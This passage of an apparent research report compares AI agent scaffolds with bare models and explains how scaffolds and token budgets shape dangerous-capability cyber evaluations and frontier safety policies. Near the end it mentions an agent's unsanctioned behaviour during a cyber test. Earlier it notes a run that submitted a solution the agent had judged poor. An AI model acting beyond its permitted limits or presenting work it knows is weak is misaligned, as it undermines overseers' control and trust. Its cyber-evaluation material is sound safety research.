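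OpenAI could have tested whether selection still helped o3 by running o1-ioi's clustering and ranking on o3's 1,024 samples. GenCluster's results with gpt-oss-120b suggest that such selection might have helped. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to give two copies of the same model the same amount of training, one on programs the pipeline had selected and the other on unselected programs by the same model. They would then test both copies on a new contest, with and without the pipeline. None of these contest projects ran that comparison.

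## Scaffolded and bare models compared across generations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed several generations of models on SWE-bench, a test in which a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project, along with the project's code. The model's patch counts if it passes the project's tests. AISI tracked the strongest model of each period with two scaffolds. One was ReAct, a minimal scaffold in which the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The other was the best scaffold outside developers had built by then.

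The difference was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI doesn't specify whether this means 40 percentage points or 40% more solved tasks. If the bare model solved 40% of the tasks, the scaffold would bring it to 80% under the first reading and 56% under the second. Either is plausible for that time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33% of a checked subset of SWE-bench with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy.

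In AISI's data, even the newest bare models historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent, so a generation of progress added less than the scaffold had added to the older model. Even if all of that progress counts as absorption, the newer models absorbed less than 100% of the scaffold's gain. On programming contests, however, OpenAI's o3 overtook its scaffolded predecessor in one generation. AISI's comparison also favors the scaffolded side, because it uses the best of many public scaffolds, which developers could tune on SWE-bench itself.

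In AISI's most recent results, which include models up to October 2025, the gap between scaffolded and bare models had narrowed. Later studies help to judge AISI's three possible explanations: scaffolds may be becoming less useful, the test may have too few hard questions, or scaffold builders may need time to catch up with newer models.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compares two scaffolds across successive models: mini-SWE-agent, a lightweight loop, and OpenCode, a full product with many more features. OpenCode's advantage on the checked subset of SWE-bench fell from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. In other model families the advantage didn't shrink steadily, perhaps because the weakest models couldn't make use of a complex scaffold.

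That decline could still come from the test, because a better bare model leaves fewer failed tasks for the scaffold to help with. Suppose a scaffold always lets a model solve 15% of the tasks it fails on its own. The scaffold would add 6 points for a model that solves 60% of the tasks alone, but only 3 points for a model that solves 80%.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for the idea that scaffold builders need time. The study tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming scaffold, on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, averaging 30.5%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases began with longer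 instructions and took 18% more turns, and the scaffold sent the whole history back to the model at every turn.

A few months of development therefore had no measurable effect on this model's performance. But the test allowed only ten minutes per task, which may have hurt the slower releases, and Alibaba's engineers may have designed later releases for newer models.

### Simple loops against commercial scaffolds

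METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, usually uses general-purpose scaffolds to measure a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Some readers suspected that commercial scaffolds would give much better results, so in February 2026 METR reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

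To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat METR's usual scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but the difference wasn't significant.

The GPT-5 result compares OpenAI's scaffold with METR's, not with a bare model. METR usually runs GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions and several others rate them. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. GPT-5 may therefore have gained from a scaffold, though no more from OpenAI's than from METR's.

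Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a user who checks in now and then, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens doesn't explain the tie, since raising Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

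In a larger comparison with newer models, *EvoX* (November 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran six scaffolds with six models on programming, command-line and web research tasks. They kept only the 691 pairs of task and model for which all six scaffolds had valid results. Their own scaffold, EvoX, came first with 56.2%, and Codex came last with 49.6%. Pi, which is little more than a minimal loop, reached 55.9%, behind EvoX by about two of the 691 pairs.

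The scaffolds differed more on particular models than they did on average. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Anthropic's Opus 5, at 74.8%, and Codex was the best for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2%. EvoX beat the average of its competitors by 10.7 points with GLM-5.3 and 7.9 with Kimi K3, but by only about half a point with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The company that develops EvoX ran this test, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the company had no reason to favour Pi, which also scored well.

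### A test of whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. It ran every model in a ReAct loop, in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, and in a scaffold that wrote a full plan before acting.

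The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A technical fault stopped many of the Anthropic models' runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, so the gaps for these models depend on whether the stopped runs count as failures.

| Model | Easier level, faulty runs excluded | Harder level, all runs | Harder level, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
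| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The Anthropic models follow the prediction closely on easier questions but not on harder ones. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap on the harder questions, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that better models won't necessarily make scaffolds less important.

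The 28-point gap probably overstates how much planning and roles add. Some of it may come from the tools, because the ReAct loop had a full web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds, which shared their tools, helped Opus almost equally, multiplying its odds of a right answer across both levels by about 3.3 and 3.6. Excluding the faulty runs may also have removed more of the harder questions from some scaffolds' results than from others'. Chance alone will also produce a small gap between the best and worst of three scores, because that gap can never be negative.

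Starace also departed from the original plan by switching off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A model can plan before it acts in its reasoning mode, so any planning it had absorbed would most likely show up there. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds matter for strong models when they answer without long reasoning, but weaker evidence of how the same models behave in normal use.

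The experiment also doesn't compare generations, because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are small, medium and large models that Anthropic sells at the same time. Even if a large model gains more from a scaffold than a small one, next year's large model may gain less than this year's.

### Small differences in accuracy, large ones in cost

Gundlach and colleagues looked at cost as well as accuracy. Their data came from a public leaderboard that runs the same models in several scaffolds, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). Such data had been rare before the leaderboard, when only two of its nine tests had results for four or more of its models in the same scaffold.

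In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one cut the price of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so such a switch is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. When they predicted scores from the test and the price, adding the identity of the scaffold improved the predictions more than adding the identity of the model.

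*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the Exgentic study by Bandel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The study ran five agent designs with each of five models on six tests. Among the commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did. But Exgentic used general-purpose agents not adapted to the individual tests, while most of the scaffolds in Gundlach and colleagues' data were built for one particular test. A scaffold that contains knowledge of the task can raise scores more than one that only organises the work.

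Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) compares three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, such as idling in a loop until time ran out, and these patterns were the same for both models in the study.

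A small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in cost. Suppose a score rises by five percentage points each time token use grows tenfold. If two scaffolds differ by five points at equal cost, the weaker one costs ten times as much to run at equal accuracy. If they differ by ten points, it costs a hundred times as much. This will matter more to a developer who pays for millions of tasks than to a researcher who wants to know the most a model can do.

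### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | What the scaffolds competed with | Tasks | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | ReAct loop | Software bugs | Almost 40% in late 2024, later less |
| METR | ReAct loop or Triframe | Mostly software, up to many hours long | None that was significant |
| Starace | ReAct loop with other tools | Questions that need research | 28 points |
| Gundlach and colleagues | General-purpose agent | Several kinds of agent task | About 100 times the cost |
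| Vats and Golev | Other full scaffolds | Command-line work | 8 points, 40 times the tokens |
| *EvoX* | Five other scaffolds | Programming and web research | 6.6 points on average |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | Earlier releases of the same scaffold | Software bugs | No trend in accuracy, 70% more tokens |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A scaffold can outperform a single call to the model by a wide margin. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Its average score on four tests rose from about 49% to 76%, and with the best scaffold it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one. Part of the gain came from moving reasoning steps from the model into ordinary program code. A model in a ReAct loop with a command line can often write and run such code itself, so a scaffold has less to add. Comparing two full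 products, such as Codex and Triframe, can't show how much either adds to a bare model.

A scaffold can only help with tasks that the model sometimes fails and could solve with support. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on GAIA's easier level, where its best score was about 85%. A scaffold's benefit also depends on the kind of help the task requires. Programming tasks often come with tests, and a bare model that can run them already has the most useful part of a verification loop. Research questions rarely come with such a check.

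Time and token limits can favour either side. In the *EvoX* comparison, Pi, the minimal loop, ran out of time on 113 of the 691 tasks, while another scaffold, Hermes, did so on two. A longer limit might have put Pi in first place, although only six of those 113 runs had a working solution when time ran out. More computation doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace's planning scaffolds outperformed ReAct with less than half as many tool calls.

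Some differences have little to do with solving the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 52,168 runs, most from four scaffolds crossed with four models. They counted separately whether a run solved its task and whether it ended normally with a result that the test could read. Even with the same model, the scaffold that did best on one measure was sometimes not the best on the other. A scaffold can therefore gain points by repairing badly formed tool calls, and a new model that makes fewer formatting mistakes will erase that gain even if it hasn't learned to plan or check its work.

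### Parts that developers removed

Engineers have also described what happened to particular parts of a scaffold as models changed, though their accounts are less controlled than these tests. The Anthropic engineer whose scaffold built the game-making program had earlier worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too soon when it believed it was running out of room for text. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Shortening the history wasn't enough to stop it, so the scaffold periodically started a fresh copy of the model with notes on the state of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 showed much less context anxiety, and the engineer removed the restarts.

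The restarts compensated for a fault that the new model no longer had. The model hadn't learned to restart itself or to write better notes, so this isn't absorption in any of the three senses. Removing the sprints with Opus 4.6 is closer to absorption, since the model then had to divide up the work without help, but Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4.6 would have done with the sprints.

The engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, but couldn't reproduce the scaffold's earlier results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The engineer kept the planner because without it the model started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it inspect the program after the main build instead of after each sprint.

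The evidence for these changes comes from a few long, expensive runs, which the engineer judged largely by using the results. The runs are enough to show that one kind of project no longer needed a given part of the scaffold, but not to measure how much of that part's benefit the new model provides without it.

### Models trained inside their own scaffold

Some developers remove parts of a scaffold, but many also train the model to work inside it. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models went through reinforcement learning in the scaffold that customers use, with the same tools and message format. Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests. They suspect that Anthropic gains from similar training, but their data can't show this. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a related finding that commercial models do best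 in their own makers' software.

Such training can make a model depend on the scaffold. *Orchard* (2026) reports on models that learned to fix software bugs in one of two scaffolds, OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent. They solved between 53.5% and 57.9% of the tasks in the scaffold they had trained with, but only between 19.0% and 28.0% in the other. They had evidently learned the format of the tool calls and the layout of the results as well as how to fix bugs.

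The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem from a developer's side. A model trained in a single scaffold can make malformed tool calls when the format changes, and it can do worse when the scaffold merely reorders the history. To address this, the developers varied the scaffolds during reinforcement learning.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives figures for this remedy. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights trained either in the scaffold ZeroClaw alone or in three scaffolds:

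| Scaffold used in the test | Before training | Trained in ZeroClaw only | Trained in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 11.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| Codex | 12.2 | 16.8 | 32.5 |

Training in one scaffold therefore helped in the other two, but much less than training in all three. The model trained in all three was even better in ZeroClaw than the one trained only there. This qualifies the result in *Orchard*. *Orchard* reports a sharp drop in an unfamiliar scaffold, but that drop doesn't show that training made the models worse there than they had been before.

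Higher-level habits seem to carry over between scaffolds more easily than formats do. In *DCAS* (2026), models that learned to plan from recordings made in one scaffold also improved in scaffolds they had never seen. But the fine-tuned models' scores varied more from scaffold to scaffold than those of any untrained model in the study. Training across several scaffolds doesn't remove the scaffold's influence either. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that switching the scaffold changed the mix of action types models used at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning across several scaffolds did.

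This makes absorption harder to measure. A model trained in its maker's scaffold might score lower in a minimal loop because it needs the scaffold's planning and checking, or only because the tool format is unfamiliar. AISI's ReAct results could therefore understate newer models' capabilities. METR's tie between ReAct and Claude Code suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for Opus 4.5. A tester can separate the two causes by keeping the familiar tools and message format and removing only the planner, the critic or the search.

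Some researchers keep the scaffold and change it while the model trains, as in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026). A separate model analyses the programming model's failed repairs and proposes new tools and guidance. The programming model then practises with them, and its new mistakes lead to further changes. The resulting model and scaffold together did better on three tests than a model trained by reinforcement learning in the fixed OpenHands scaffold. Because the model still uses its scaffold after training, the result doesn't show how much it could do alone.

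### Whether scaffolds will fade or move to harder tasks

The argument that scaffolds will fade is based on results from individual tasks. The advantage of the best scaffolds on SWE-bench shrank, Pi's minimal loop nearly won a contest among six scaffolds, and months of work on Qwen Code didn't improve results with the model held fixed. Developers also have a financial reason to train the gains into the model, because they pay for training once but for a scaffold's extra tokens on every task. Future models may also write their own tools as needed, though Gundlach and colleagues consider this less likely.

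Rodionov's experiments include a small example of a newer model managing with less help. The models had to navigate a maze, sometimes after seven practice mazes. GPT-5.5 did worse after the practice, perhaps because the extra material distracted it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better after practice at one reasoning setting and had mixed results at a higher one. If models get better at learning from their own experience, developers will have less reason to write procedures for them.

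The opposing forecast is that scaffolds will keep moving to tasks that models can't yet do reliably. As models improve, people give them longer and harder work, where plans again go wrong, errors go unnoticed, and there is more material than one model can read. The Anthropic engineer expects the range of useful scaffolds to move rather than shrink, and Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay as important as they are or become more so. In the previous section, a model that no longer needed a scaffold for the olympiad still nearly doubled its score on research-level mathematics with one.

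Rodionov also offers evidence for this side from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, a scaffold written for these games beat a general one, although it gave the model no extra facts about the rules. Part of the difference came from restarting levels at the right time. The general agent's description of the game included instructions for this, but the model didn't follow them reliably, and leaving the restarts to a short program closed 34% to 60% of the gap. The better scores also took more tokens, so extra computation may account for some of the gain.

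Under both forecasts, the scaffold's benefit on any fixed task eventually shrinks as the bare model approaches a perfect score. The forecasts differ about tasks at the edge of what each new model can do. A fair test would use new tasks for every generation, chosen so that each bare model solves about half of them, and then add the same scaffold under the same token limit. SWE-bench can't provide this test because its tasks stay the same while the models improve. The closest example is the engineer's evaluator, which caught problems throughout the project with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it was a waste of money on the easier features, but on the hardest ones it still found buttons that did nothing.

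## How scaffolds are used in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The scaffold represents the effort a capable attacker would put into using the model, so a dangerous model can look safe if the scaffold is too weak.

### Choosing the test conditions

An evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and what access they would have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 15, 2025, derives most of the test conditions from this. For a cyber test, the choices are roughly these:

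1. **The version of the model.** Safety training makes models refuse dangerous requests, which would hide what they can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses.
2. **The tools and scaffold.** OpenAI commits to using the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the model's weights, it should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.
3. **The limits.** The evaluator decides how many attempts the model gets, and how many steps, tokens or dollars it can spend on each.
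4. **The test of success.** In many cyber tasks, the model either finds a hidden piece of text, called a flag, or it doesn't. A program can check this without error.
5. **The warning level.** Before the test, OpenAI sets a score that would suggest the model may have reached a risk threshold.

A 2024 experiment on one set of models and tasks showed that the scaffold, the limits and the test of success can each change an evaluation's result.

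### Project Naptime

Meta released a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2 in 2024 and concluded that language models still needed to improve a great deal. In its hardest tasks, the model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with one input that would trigger a flaw. The model could not write any reasoning, run the program or revise an input that almost worked.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the tests again in Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and observe the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and a program checked every reported success. These are the scores, where 1 is perfect, on tasks with a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

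| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand describe an improvement of up to twenty times over Meta's own figure of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. That compares one attempt in Meta's test with ten attempts using Naptime, which first reached 1.00 at ten. The scaffold also made a large difference with only one attempt. Repeated sampling could not make up for its absence, because every success with the original prompt earned only half marks, and Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

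Not all of the gain came from tools and checks. The original prompt also banned reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo could have written a chain of thought without any scaffold, but Glazunov and Brand didn't test that separately. The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for the weaker models. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

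The gain was smaller on the other group of tasks, which covers more advanced memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's test and 0.76 with 20 attempts in Naptime. Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably raised its score with the original prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. A single attempt in Naptime, which used the same tool, scored 0.36. Most of the apparent gain from a single attempt therefore came from better scoring, and the scaffold helped mainly by making further attempts much more productive.

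Some of the tasks also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55. On the corrected tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower in Naptime than with the original prompt when given one attempt (0.22 against 0.27), but much higher when given twenty (0.58 against 0.32).

Glazunov and Brand did not think GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score showed that it could do a security researcher's work. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look. Their project, Naptime, soon moved on to real software. It developed into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it in early October, the same day they received the report.

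### The token budget

Evaluators also have to decide how long a model may work. This made little difference for older models, because they soon lost track of what they had tried or got stuck after a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models released around November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their history, since no model could read all of it at once. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

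The effects of the token budget and the scaffold are hard to separate, because a larger budget is useless to a model that can't keep track of its work, and the history tool helps only if there are tokens left to spend. AISI could not measure how much the scaffold and the model each contributed, but newer models gained more than older ones from extra tokens in the same type of scaffold.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustrative example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so an attempt with 1.25 billion tokens might cost $250. A government or a criminal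 group could easily afford one such attempt, but an evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each would pay $250,000.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten short attempts at a task cost $20 in total and one succeeds, or $20 per success. With a longer limit, the ten cost $80 and five succeed, or $16 per success. With a very long limit, they cost $300 and six succeed, or $50 per success, because the failed attempts continue long after they have gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the middle one here.

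That is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can underestimate the most a model can do. In this example, the model succeeds one more time under the very long limit, and an attacker with a valuable target might be willing to pay for that.

Larger budgets also help some tasks much more than others. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. For cyber tests, though, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI said in July 2026 that readers should always interpret the results together with the budget.

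### Tests for trends and tests for risk

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test models below their full capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks time horizons on short, self-contained cyber tasks, giving every model the same simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that models released years apart can be compared. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months.

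These figures are a poor guide to what the newest models can do with more help. Even under the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI designed the test to understate ability, so a developer who relied on the trend figures could wrongly judge a model to be safe.

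To get closer to a real attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must complete many linked steps. *The Last Ones* imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation they used, without levelling off.

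Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts and *Cooling Tower*, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts, up from two in the initial results reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

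Ten attempts can't give a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck, although the success on *Cooling Tower* makes a real improvement more likely. Ten failures don't show that a model is incapable of a task, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. AISI has released a tool called optstop that makes better use of a limited testing budget by continuing where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

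The risk implied by a success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. A failed attempt in AISI's ranges only uses up tokens, but on a real network it might alert the defenders, who could then block later attempts.

Ranges can overstate the danger as well as understate it. AISI's two ranges had no active defenders, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concludes from the results that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended company networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Better scaffolds and larger budgets don't correct this kind of error, because they make the attacker more realistic but not the target. AISI plans to add defences to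 its future ranges.

More realistic tests carry their own risks, because a model with good tools and network access may act outside the test. AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it described security changes to its test systems.

### From a score to a decision

OpenAI runs automatic tests first. Staff put the results, and anything that might affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

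The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, using tools but without human involvement, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. No test score corresponds exactly to either definition, so someone has to judge whether success on a simulated network would carry over to real ones, and whether a better scaffold could make up for the model's failures.

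The definition of "Critical" also refers explicitly to a model with tools, so a bare model's score is not enough to determine whether it meets this threshold. The risk is the same whether a model plans an attack in its own chain of thought or follows a planner in the scaffold, but the distinction matters for safeguards. If most of the ability comes from an elaborate scaffold, an attacker has to build or obtain one, whereas once training has moved the ability into the model, anyone with access to the model and a few ordinary tools can use it.

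### What the policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of several AI companies. Two of the common elements are an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities, and a schedule for when and how often to test. METR also notes that the policies differ in their details, and those details matter when scaffolds later improve.

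OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly calls for strong elicitation and treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities, because scaffolds keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests "as needed", but sets no interval for retesting released models.

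OpenAI has to consider fine-tuning by outsiders when it tests a model whose weights it will release. It also has to reassess a model if it later allows fine-tuning or releases the weights, and doing so makes the earlier assessment out of date.

The framework has looser rules for models that OpenAI makes from earlier ones. If OpenAI distils or fine-tunes a model from one that stayed below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. Experiments on absorption provide such a reason in some cases, since after training, models sometimes scored higher without a scaffold than they first had with one. The framework does require OpenAI to assess distilled models with unexpectedly large gains, but someone has to notice the gain first. A safer rule would require new tests whenever a developer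 trains a model on the output of a strong scaffold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 28, 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound and adds that OpenAI leaves "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It does not specify the size of these margins and has no rule about fine-tuning by outsiders.

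Unlike the older framework, it does set an interval. For its most capable models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model's safety report. This is a decision about a report, which may or may not involve new tests. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update,
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or
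- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code of practice.

The first exception is awkward when scaffolds improve, because outsiders can find ways to get much more out of a released model even if its weights stay the same, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime. OpenAI can learn whether that has happened only by testing the old model with the new scaffold. The framework also allows lighter tests when OpenAI updates a model or has reason to believe that the model's risks have changed. A much better public scaffold could be such a reason, but OpenAI doesn't list it as an example.

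Anthropic has relied on a margin as well. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to introduce stronger safeguards and do a follow-up assessment. A large enough margin would cover later improvements in scaffolds. But a low score alone doesn't show that the margin is large, because the Naptime scaffold raised one score from almost zero to 0.71 without any change to the model.

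The policy has since changed a great deal. Anthropic, which calls it a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026), released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a central place to Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, contents and outside review. A Risk Report can cover several models at once, including some that Anthropic has not released. These reports let the company revise its judgement without waiting for a new release, which is useful when the same weights can become more dangerous over time.

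Thresholds can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing two of the company's reports therefore has to check whether the model, the elicitation or the threshold changed between them.

### Safety cases and decisions in 2026

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power, and in AI they could force a developer to explain why a test was strong enough instead of only reporting the score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Reinforcement learning is one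 of the main ways models learn to do what scaffolds do, so a review at this stage could reveal a jump in ability long before release.

OpenAI then published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model and again before its public release, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. The safeguards in this summary concern containment, monitoring and review, and don't specify which scaffolds or budgets testers must use or how soon they must test again.

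OpenAI's decisions about the Astra model show how the company applied its framework. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol.

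This fits an important part of the stated policy. The governance framework says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. With Astra, OpenAI announced its doubts more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to confirm them. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and *Path to Astra* sets out stronger safeguards for this level.

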